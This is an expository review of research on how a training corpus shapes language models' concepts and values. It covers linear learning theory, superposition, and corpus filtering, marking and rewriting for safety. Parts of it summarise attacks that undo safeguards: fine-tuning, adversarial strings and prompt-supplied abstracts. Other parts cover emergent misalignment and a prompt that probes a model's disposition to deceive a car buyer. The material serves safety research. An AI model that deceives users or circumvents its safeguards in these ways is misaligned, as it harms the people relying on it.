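Suppose a developer removes every mention of flying and swimming from the corpus. The canary and the salmon now have the same two properties, growing and moving, so *s*² for the distinction between them is 2 − 2 = 0. Training no longer pushes them apart, and no direction in the finished representation separates them, apart from traces of the random starting weights. The other distinctions survive. For oak and rose, *s* stays at 1, and for animals and plants it falls only from 1.73 to 1.56.

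A less thorough filter has a much weaker effect. If it removes flying but leaves swimming, the value for the canary–salmon distinction falls to about 0.65 and the learning time rises from 6.9τ to about 10τ. The network still learns the distinction. To prevent this, the filter has to remove every property on which the two animals differ.

In larger and noisier data, a category can also be too weak to learn even though examples of it are present. Saxe and colleagues consider a corpus of *N*ₒ items and *N*ₚ properties, containing a category of *K*ₒ items that tend to share *K*ₚ properties. Each of these properties occurs with probability *p* in members of the category, and the background probability is *q*. They define the category's coherence as

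*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² / *q*(1 − *q*)] × *K*ₒ*K*ₚ / √(*N*ₒ*N*ₚ).

The network learns the category only if *C* is greater than 1, and learns it better as *C* increases.

Their example has 1,000 items and 1,600 properties. If *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.1, the term in square brackets is 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties then has a coherence of 1,600/1,265, or 1.26, and the network can learn it. With 30 of each, the coherence is 0.71 and it can't. If we keep the category of 40 items but double the numbers of items and properties in the rest of the corpus, its coherence falls to about 0.63. In this model, adding unrelated data can therefore prevent the network from learning a concept, even when all the examples of it remain in the corpus.

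### Where the assumptions fail

The exact solution requires a linear network, squared error, small random starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. Large models don't fully meet any of these conditions. For medical images, the conditions on starting weights and inputs matter most.

Uncorrelated inputs give the network no information about how items resemble each other before it learns their properties. The words "canary" and "salmon" are arbitrary symbols, but photographs of the two animals look different. An image model can represent that difference, or the one between a liver and a kidney, even if its training never requires it to. Removing names and properties from an image corpus would therefore probably have less effect than the worked example suggests.

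Saxe and colleagues show that two networks trained on the same data end up with nearly identical similarities between items if they start from small random weights, but can end up with different ones if they start from large random weights. The label-supervised chest X-ray models, whose neighbours changed so much with the random seed, started from DINOv3's weights, so the theory doesn't cover them.

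Saxe and colleagues also point out that a linear network can't handle anything that depends on context, such as who did what to whom. Language models constantly have to handle such dependencies.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar analysis to predicting the next word. Contexts replace items, the words that can follow them replace properties, and concepts emerge as the main patterns of variation in the training data. The exact solution for the course of training still requires squared-error loss, whereas language models normally use cross-entropy.

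Other researchers have studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. Their starting point is a table that compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)).

If two words each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and occur together with a probability of 1 in 100,000, *M* is 10. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), the main modes of this table correspond to attributes of meaning, such as whether a noun is plural. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that words tend to co-occur less the farther apart they are in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. An embedding with *d* numbers keeps only the *d* strongest modes, so finer distinctions need longer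 embeddings.

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the theory to concepts that appear in more than one context. The paper's example is shapes in different colours, but organs in CT and MRI are a similar case. A network may have one direction that separates livers from kidneys on CT slices and another that does so on MRI slices. The cosine of the angle between them, α, is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

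This angle determines whether a probe trained on CT will work on MRI. The probe's error rate on MRI is approximately Φ(−*k*α), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *k* is half the distance between the two organs' average MRI representations, divided by the spread around them. For *k* = 2, the probe misclassifies about 2% of MRI slices if α is 1, 12% if α is 0.6, and 50% if α is 0.

In a linear network, α ends at

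α = (1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂)).

Here ν₁ measures how much the difference between the organs in the input images depends on the type of scan, and ν₂ measures the same for the training targets. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6, and if either is 0, α is 1. So a concept can become consistent across contexts if either the images or the labels are consistent.

Yang and colleagues found that α depends more on the inputs and less on the targets in networks that use ReLU, a common non-linear step that sets negative numbers to zero. The linear theory may therefore understate how much the images matter. They also proved that non-linear steps weaken the match between contexts, and found evidence of this in DINOv3 and in Google's language model Gemma 4.

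### Counting facts in a language model's training data

If stronger co-occurrence makes a distinction easier to learn, facts that appear often in a corpus should have simpler representations than rare ones. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* with 24 factual relations, such as a country and its largest city or a company and its chief executive. They used two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI and an older open model, GPT-J, all with public training data.

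A model should complete the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". The representation of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer is *s*, and the final representation, from which the model predicts the next word, is *o*. Merullo and colleagues approximated the many non-linear steps between the two with one linear map, *o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*. To find *W*, they measured how much each number in *o* changes when each number in *s* changes slightly, and averaged the results over eight examples of the relation. They chose the scaling factor β separately for each relation.

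They then measured the map's faithfulness and causality on other examples of the relation. Faithfulness is the share of cases in which the map and the model predict the same word. Causality is the share in which an edit based on the map changes the model's answer as intended. For example, an edit might alter the representation of Miles Davis so that the model predicts "guitar". They relied mainly on causality because an early version of a model can score well on faithfulness by predicting the same word every time.

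The co-occurrence counts come from a search of the OLMo models' training text, roughly 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), in the order the models received them. A subject and object counted as co-occurring if both appeared in the same training sequence. A relation's average co-occurrence count had a correlation of 0.82 with its causality score, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object alone.

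Causality scores averaged above 0.9 once the subjects and objects of a relation had co-occurred in the pretraining data an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters), 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B (1 billion). Smaller models may therefore need more examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

The causality score measures how editing a representation affects the model's output. Merullo and colleagues did not alter the corpus, so the score doesn't show that co-occurrence caused the representation. Frequent relations may also be simpler, or writers may express them more uniformly. Relations with high enough counts already had high causality scores after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the total, which helps to separate the effect of frequency from that of training length. A direct test would be to add sentences about randomly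 chosen relations to the corpus and check whether those relations' scores rose.

A model can recall most of the facts in a relation even when the relation's causality score is low. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B gave the correct constellation for a star 84% of the time, although the stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The causality score for this relation was 44%, so the model must have retrieved many of these facts in a way that a single linear map doesn't capture.

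The relationship also allows researchers to estimate word frequencies in an unknown corpus from a model's representations. Merullo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to OLMo-7B and used it to predict how often objects such as "The Beatles" appeared in GPT-J's training data. Its predictions were within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 42% when it used only answer probabilities and accuracy. Some errors were much larger, such as a prediction of 974,550 mentions of the constellation Boötes, which had 2,817.

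### Do evaluative concepts follow the same rule?

For a fact, researchers can count how often the subject and object occur together. Evaluative concepts, such as whether a joke is original or an argument is fair, have no single object that occurs with each subject. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied 1,270 criteria for judging texts in eight areas, including humour, peer review and press releases. They found no overall relationship between how often a criterion's name occurs and how capable a model had to be to grasp the criterion.

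Their method tests whether one language model can convey a criterion to another:

1. The first model receives a description of the criterion and uses it to label texts "yes" or "no".
2. The second model receives only the texts and labels, and writes a description that could have produced them.
3. The researchers apply both descriptions to new texts and measure how much information the two sets of labels share.

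They ran the test on 14 finished models from five families, with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, and ranked them by performance on 240 judgments that a program can check. For each criterion, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores. They call the curve's midpoint the onset of acquisition, the capability at which models have got about halfway to their best score.

They measured frequency by counting how often the words in each criterion's name, and its pairs of adjacent words, appear in Dolma, the corpus used to train the OLMo models. If more frequent names led to earlier acquisition, the correlation between frequency and onset would be negative. It was +0.033, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.022 to +0.088. The correlation was negative, as expected, for press releases (−0.18), but positive for creative writing (+0.12) and humour (+0.13). "Active voice", for example, consists of very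 common words but had an onset near the capability of the strongest model.

This doesn't contradict Merullo and colleagues, since the two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Merullo and colleagues | Spangher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 24 factual relations | 1,270 criteria for judging texts |
| What they counted | subject and object together | words in the criterion's name |
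| Where they counted | the models' own training data | Dolma, as a stand-in |
| What they measured | a linear map inside the model | transfer of a criterion between models |
| How they tracked learning | stages of training | finished models of different capability |

Some of these differences would hide a real effect of frequency. The words in the criteria's names typically appear around a million times each. If the relevant threshold is a few thousand, as it was for facts, nearly all the names could be far above it. The onsets are also uncertain. For 884 of the 1,270 criteria, scores were still rising at the strongest model, so the midpoint of the curve is partly a guess about models that were not tested. This noise pushes a correlation towards zero.

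A more basic reason to expect evaluative concepts to behave differently is that millions of texts are concise without mentioning concision, and a text that mentions it may be long-winded. In the worked example, the network learned to separate animals from plants without either word, because several properties occurred together. Similarly, a language model could learn to recognise concise writing from the many stylistic features that accompany it, however rarely the phrase "concise wording" appears. This would depend on how strongly those features vary together across the corpus, which Spangher and colleagues did not measure.

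Values probably resemble these criteria more than they resemble facts. Honesty, for example, appears in trial transcripts, novels and customer reviews, often without the word. It also applies across topics, as the difference between male and female applies across species in one of Saxe and colleagues' examples. Counting the word "honesty" would therefore be a poor way to predict whether a model will have the concept. Counting examples of honest and dishonest conduct might be better, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from criteria for judging jokes and press releases.

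Spangher and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to learn some evaluative concepts. For 65 criteria, scores levelled off below the target as models became more capable, and concepts tied to identity and social groups were overrepresented among them. But the number of such criteria fell to 12 with one alternative measure of capability and rose to 273 with another. Of the 65, 41 concerned humour, and the texts for these were short jokes from Reddit, which can hardly show qualities such as a comic persona a writer has kept up for years. When the researchers used published humour pieces instead, the scores for these criteria rose, while those for a comparison group did not.

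### The order in which emotions become steerable

Comparing finished models can't show the order in which one model learns its concepts. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked how the language model Crystal represented six emotions during training. At several checkpoints (saved versions of the model), they collected its representations of paired prompts, one that evoked an emotion and one that didn't, and found the direction along which the paired representations differed most. They then added this direction to the model's activations and had ChatGPT rate how strongly the output expressed the emotion.

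Adding the anger direction had no notable effect until about 68% of training was complete, after which the effect rose sharply. Anger and fear became steerable first, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and less reliably. The anger direction looked like noise in every layer until 48% of training, but after 68% it closely matched the model's responses to new prompts in the higher layers.

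The model could express anger on request before adding the direction had any effect. As with the constellations, a model can have an ability before the corresponding concept takes a simple linear form, and the concept may never take one. She and her colleagues briefly fine-tuned every checkpoint on conversations before testing it, so the timings may not apply exactly to the pretrained model.

The theory might explain the order, since anger and fear may have stronger patterns in the corpus than surprise or disgust. To test this, someone would have to measure those patterns or retrain the model with more text about one emotion. She and her colleagues leave the influence of different corpora to future work.

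### Competition for space

A model may not represent a concept separately even when the corpus contains enough examples of it, because a representation has a limited number of dimensions. This limit is strict in a linear network. If the network in the worked example had only two numbers in its representation, it would learn only the two strongest modes. It would correctly predict that canaries and salmon grow and move, but it would predict flying at 0.5 for both, and further training would not separate the two animals.

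Non-linear networks can exceed this limit through superposition, storing more features than the representation has dimensions. A representation with *d* dimensions can hold only *d* perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Features can share the space as long as only a few are active at once.

For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The cosine between any two is then −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Each active feature now reads at half its true strength because the other interferes with it.

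In principle, a decoder can recover such features perfectly if few are active at once and there is no noise. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that real models decode imperfectly, so interference between overlapping concepts causes errors. They used the angles between concepts to predict which combinations language models would get wrong. The predictions worked for questions that require combining two facts and for recalling facts in different languages.

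A simple calculation shows why rare concepts are at a disadvantage. Suppose a common feature is active on a share *q* of inputs and a rare one on a share *p*, each at strength 1. Leaving out the rare feature costs an average squared error of *p*. Storing it in a direction whose cosine with the common feature is *c* costs *c*²(*p* + *q*), because each feature distorts the reading of the other. Storing it is therefore worthwhile only if

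*c*² < *p* / (*p* + *q*).

If both features are active on 10% of inputs, the cosine between their directions can be as high as 0.71. If the rare one is active on only 0.1%, the cosine must be below 0.10, so the rare feature's direction must be almost perpendicular to the common feature's. Such a direction becomes harder to find as common features fill the space. The model may then drop the rare concept or merge it with a similar one, as the two-number network did with canary and salmon.

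The calculation assumes a linear readout and weights all errors equally. A ReLU can remove some interference, and a rare concept may be worth representing if it greatly improves predictions when it occurs. Still, competition for space could help explain why OLMo-1B needed about four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B before it represented facts linearly.

### Experiments that change the corpus

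Most evidence on language models relates the statistics of an existing corpus to a model trained on it. A few recent experiments have changed the corpus instead.

Lu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice" and "walk left". They varied the share of all possible commands in the training data from 4% to 80% but always used 100,000 training examples, so a model with fewer distinct commands received each one more often. Models trained on 8% of the commands arranged the concepts differently from models trained on 80%, with different pairs overlapping. Across the models, accuracy was lowest on combinations of concepts that overlapped heavily.

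This experiment changed the variety of the corpus but not its size, so the effect of variety is easier to isolate than in most comparisons of finished models, although some of the difference in arrangement could come from the random seed. The result concerns the angles between concepts such as "jump" and "left", which appear in the corpus at every level of variety, so it gives little evidence about whether a model would fail to form a concept that was missing from its corpus.

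In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) added concepts to models that had already finished pretraining. They took 1,000 real concepts, half concrete (such as "dog") and half abstract (such as "love"), along with facts about them from a public database. They replaced each concept's name with an invented word so that the models could not already know the facts under that name, then trained four language models on the resulting sentences.

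At intervals during the training of GPT-2 Large, researchers identified each concept's circuit, the part of the network that was enough to preserve at least 70% of the model's performance on facts about the concept. The circuits became denser as the model learned, mostly in the first one and a half passes through the data. The model tended to have learned concepts with denser circuits better, with a rank correlation of about 0.45. It also tended to forget those concepts more when the researchers then trained it on unrelated biographies.

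To study competition, Yao and colleagues trained models on each concept together with the 100 others most similar to it in meaning, 100 of medium similarity, or the 100 least similar. The table shows the average probability the models then gave to correct answers about the concept.

| Model | Most similar | Medium | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.575 | 0.672 | 0.759 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
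| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.881 |

In every model, similar concepts interfered with each other the most. This fits both the theory and superposition, because similar concepts differ in fewer properties and are likely to have overlapping representations. The effect came from the choice of training texts, since each model learned the same concept alongside different ones. The order of the texts also mattered. Learning first which concepts are kinds of others improved later learning of synonyms and antonyms by 64%.

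However, a model may learn an invented name without forming a new concept. If the sentences describe a "blick" as having four legs and being able to run, the model may attach the word to its existing representation of dogs. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models connect new names and facts to existing concepts than of how those concepts first form.

Language models trained only on historical text are a closer test of what happens when a concept is absent. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one such model. Others include talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cut-off, and StoriesLM, a family of models with different cut-off dates. No text from 1913 mentions transistors or antibiotics, so the 1913 model can't have learned about them from their names. It might still group some of the relevant ideas, as a network that has lost "flies" can still use "swims".

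So far, the evidence on models trained only on historical text mainly concerns their behaviour. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but commercial models did better when they had to write their own answers. Training on a historical corpus seems to make a model's predictions about the period more accurate, but writing good answers also depends on things like model size and post-training, where commercial models have a large advantage.

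Inspecting the representations would be more informative. Researchers could train probes on historical models with successive cut-off dates and check when a distinction first becomes readable, such as between "computer" meaning a machine and "computer" meaning a person who does calculations. They would need to keep the amount and type of text similar across dates, because far more text survives from later periods.

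## Having a concept and holding a value: what filtering a corpus shows

A corpus that stops in 1913 leaves out antibiotics because of its date. Developers also leave text out on purpose, usually because they consider it harmful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of a language model's pretraining corpus, and then using separate post-training to teach the model a set of principles. If a corpus decides which concepts a model has, choosing the corpus might seem to choose the model's values as well. That argument has three premises:

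1. The corpus fixes which distinctions a model draws.
2. Training can make a model care only about distinctions that it draws.
3. The model comes to weigh those distinctions as its corpus does.

Therefore, the model's values follow from its corpus.

Here, a model "cares about" a distinction, or holds a value, if the distinction consistently affects what the model itself does. For example, a model that values honesty tells users the truth even when a lie would get the task done faster.

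The first two premises alone would show only that a corpus limits which values a model can hold. If a model can tell honest statements from dishonest ones, developers could train it to prefer either kind. The argument needs premise 3 to get from that limit to a particular value.

The imaging evidence is relevant only to premise 1 and only partly supports it. The choice of training images can affect what a linear probe reads out, but so can the training objective, and DINOv3 separated organs even though it was trained mostly on photographs.

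Even this much applies to language models only by analogy. Texts about fraud often condemn it, excuse it or explain how to commit it, whereas an X-ray showing pneumonia contains no judgment of the disease. Language models also learn by predicting text that people wrote, so they tend to produce similar text, and post-training then changes this tendency. The imaging studies have no equivalent, so only experiments on language models can test premises 2 and 3.

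### Recognising deception and deceiving

A model can have a concept of deception, predict that people will deceive, or be disposed to deceive. Different prompts test for each.

| | Example prompt | What the answer indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what deception is | "A seller winds back a car's mileage counter before a buyer sees it. Is this deception?" | whether the model can classify the act |
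| Predicting that others deceive | "A dealer knows that a car's gearbox is failing. He is desperate for a sale, and a buyer asks about faults. What will he probably say?" | what the model expects of the dealer |
| Being disposed to deceive | "You are selling my car. The gearbox is failing. Write a reply to a buyer who asks about faults." | whether the model itself hides the fault |

An honest model should answer yes to the first prompt, might well predict a lie in response to the second, and should mention the gearbox in response to the third. A fraud investigator needs the abilities tested by the first two prompts but should not be disposed to deceive. One reply would not establish a disposition, so researchers would also have to vary the stakes, the instructions and the chance of being caught.

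A model's predictions are harder to separate from its dispositions before post-training, because the model responds to every prompt by continuing the text. If the prompt introduces an AI assistant, the model predicts what the assistant would write, and that prediction is also the model's behaviour. This makes premise 3 plausible for models without post-training.

Some evidence from inside models suggests that a model can have a concept before it shows the matching behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies a feature for a "toxic persona" that becomes more active when a model is fine-tuned on incorrect advice. When the researchers artificially activated this feature in the original model, before any such fine-tuning, the model became better at predicting every dataset of incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost every dataset of correct advice. The original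 model could therefore already represent something like this character.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on code-writing models, cites evidence that a model may still represent a request as harmful even when it complies. If so, harmful fine-tuning can change what a model does with a concept without erasing the concept.

### Adding toxic text to pretraining

If models must recognise toxicity to learn to avoid it, removing all toxic text from a corpus could make toxicity harder to train away. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text.

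They started with a toy transformer that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. They defined the entanglement of a feature as

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over every other feature *j*,

where each *v* is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it shares a line with one of them. With 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one feature must have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. In the trained models, the common features averaged about 0.8. A feature with few training examples was more entangled than that, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added examples.

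When two features are entangled, editing one also changes the other. If the directions for toxicity and informality have a cosine of 0.8, moving a representation one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from informality. A model with a better-separated toxicity direction should be easier to correct without side effects.

Li and colleagues then trained versions of OLMo-1B from scratch on mixtures of C4, a filtered collection of web text, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied the 4chan share of the corpus from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%, so the corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different seeds on each mixture.

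To find toxicity inside the models, they used 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless text about demographic groups, with human ratings. They ran each statement through a model and recorded the activations of its 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. For each head, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the statements and tested it on the rest. The probe's weights give a direction for toxicity in that head.

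Average probe accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference is small, and the interval appears to describe variation between heads, not between training runs. The model trained on 4chan text also had more heads with very accurate probes, which matters more than the average because the next step used only the best heads. The researchers measured entanglement only in the toy model, so the claim that toxicity is less entangled in OLMo-1B is an inference from these probes.

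They next steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 heads along the probe directions during text generation, at weak, medium or strong settings. The prompts came from ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. The last column of the table is the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages its general ability to predict words.

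| Treatment | 4chan share | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 0% | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 10% | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
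| Medium steering | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model that had read 4chan was more toxic. With any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model.

Comparing equal steering strengths exaggerates the benefit, however, because medium and strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model, which gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The probes were trained on ToxiGen statements, which may be why the steering worked so well on that test.

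The results after fine-tuning are stronger evidence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the 10% model scored 27.5 and 13.0. Their losses were almost the same, at 2.71 and 2.73. The pattern was the same after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, but the differences were only about two points.

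Li and colleagues also attacked the models with strings of text optimised to make them comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The toxicity of the posts may not explain all of these results, because adding 4chan also added more text, and forum posts are shorter and more informal than most of C4. A control model trained with the same number of polite forum posts would help separate these effects from the effect of toxicity. The researchers also chose the 10% mixture because it gave the lowest toxicity after steering, which favours it in later comparisons on the same tests. Above 10%, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's.

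The experiment supports only a weaker version of premise 2, which isn't enough for the argument. Steering more than halved the clean model's toxicity on ToxiGen, so the clean model must have represented toxicity to some extent. More exposure to toxic text seems to make the behaviour easier to change.

Premise 3 is less well supported. It correctly predicts that the model with the more toxic corpus will produce more toxic text before post-training, but after DPO that model produced less toxic text than the other. Researchers could also make the output more toxic by steering the same activations in the opposite direction, so having a concept does little by itself to determine how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal with added documents about misbehaving AI systems and suggests that the same process might explain it.

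### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked best against specific technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They focused mainly on open-weight models. Anyone can download and fine-tune these models, so refusals learned in post-training offer little protection.

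Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. Any document in the corpus with at least two of these terms went to the next stage, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents.
2. A small text classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, judged whether each of these was really about the dangerous topics or only shared some vocabulary with them.

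The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the language model. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, replacing the removed documents so that every model received the same amount of text.

The researchers measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they gave the model each choice separately and checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Models trained on filtered data scored at about chance on this version, and their scores on unrelated subjects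 did not noticeably fall.

The filtered models were also hard to retrain on the removed topics. Attackers can typically undo safeguards added in post-training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics, and filtering still gave substantial resistance. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's representations of harmful text. An attacker could train for longer, but the researchers think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

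However, filtered models could still use information given in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

Filtering had therefore removed facts from the models' memory, but the models could still use those facts when given them in an abstract. Doing so probably requires related concepts, such as viruses and genes, which the models could have learned from the remaining biology texts. But the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so answering them may often have required only careful reading.

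How much a filter removes depends on the model and the threshold. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic scored pretraining documents for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where random guessing would score 25%. The filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, without a significant drop on standard tests of general knowledge, code and prose.

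### Why moral concepts are different

Filtering makes models safer in *Deep Ignorance* but harder to correct in the toxicity experiment. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters remove different kinds of content. A fact about modifying a virus is precise and appears in few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on it can't easily reproduce it, so a filter can take away the ability to give dangerous instructions. It can't take away the ability to be rude, because writing an insult or agreeing to a harmful request takes no specialised knowledge.

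Moral concepts are also far harder to isolate in a corpus. To remove the concept of honesty as thoroughly as the hypothetical filter removed the difference between canaries and salmon, a developer would have to remove text containing broken promises, cross-examinations, apologies and most plots in fiction.

Even if a developer managed to remove a moral concept, the model could behave worse. Without the concept of a lie, it could still write false statements whenever they were a likely continuation, but it would have lost a means of noticing them, and post-training would have less existing knowledge to build on. A moral concept therefore differs from a fact needed for a harmful act, because the model may need the concept to show restraint. The toxicity results are consistent with this, but none of these experiments came close to removing a moral concept completely.

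Rathi and Radford (2026) add an important qualification in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, because they trained models to refuse questions on a subject almost absent from their corpus. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered the corpus in two ways, either removing whole documents or replacing only the medical words and phrases with a placeholder. Replacing words and phrases left the largest model predicting medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation, compared with only about 30 times less for removing documents.

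They then fine-tuned the largest models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests. The model trained with medical phrases removed refused about twice as many new health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed learned the task badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

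Linear probes help explain how a model can refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Probes separated medical from non-medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank with model size. But probes on the filtered models did much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models were distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar text. That distinction is enough to refuse all medical questions, but not to treat one branch of medicine differently from another.

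So a model can learn to act on a category without having the concept people use to define it, as long as some other distinction picks out the same cases. This weakens the link between premises 1 and 2, because a developer who removes a subject may leave behind, or create, another distinction that training can use. Unfamiliarity would not distinguish toxic sentences from harmless ones, since most words in toxic sentences also occur in harmless ones. It would work even less well for deception, because a lie can contain exactly the same words as a true statement.

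### Labelling harmful text

Developers can keep harmful text and mark it instead of removing it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach to pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, building on earlier work with control markers. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens of text. They scored each sentence for toxicity with an automatic classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on the score. The model learned to predict the markers along with the text. To get acceptable output, a user starts the text with the "good" marker.

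Korbak and colleagues compared pretraining with markers to several other methods, including filtering, on three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code. Ordinary pretraining gave an average toxicity score (the classifier's probability that a text is toxic) of 0.0141, while pretraining with markers gave 0.0011. Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted output, but it did the most damage to the models' general abilities on the personal information and Python tasks. Markers gave the best overall balance between reducing unwanted output and preserving general abilities.

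Introducing the markers early also helped. For personal information, marking the whole corpus gave a score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when the researchers pretrained normally for the first half and used markers only in the second. However, an automated search for prompts that elicit bad output kept finding more effective ones through all ten rounds, whichever method the researchers used.

The markers show that premise 3 is ambiguous. The marked and unmarked corpora contain the same toxic sentences, but the models trained on them behave very differently. A large corpus contains abuse, complaints about abuse and rules against it, so there is no single way it "weighs" toxicity. A model's behavior depends partly on which of these kinds of text the prompt leads it to continue. Markers let a developer choose explicitly, and the model can presumably still write toxic text if someone starts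 the prompt with the "bad" marker.

### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined markers with rewriting. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had a language model rewrite texts with scores of 1 to 3, adding context and warnings. For instance, a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The researchers turned the worst texts into dialogues in which a speaker refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text. When the model generates an answer, a search procedure can drop any draft that is likely to lead to the tag.

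The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 600 billion tokens. They were then fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuned again on school mathematics. Right after the safety fine-tuning, all the models refused almost every harmful request. Differences between them emerged after the fine-tuning on mathematics, which often weakens refusals even though it is unrelated to safety.

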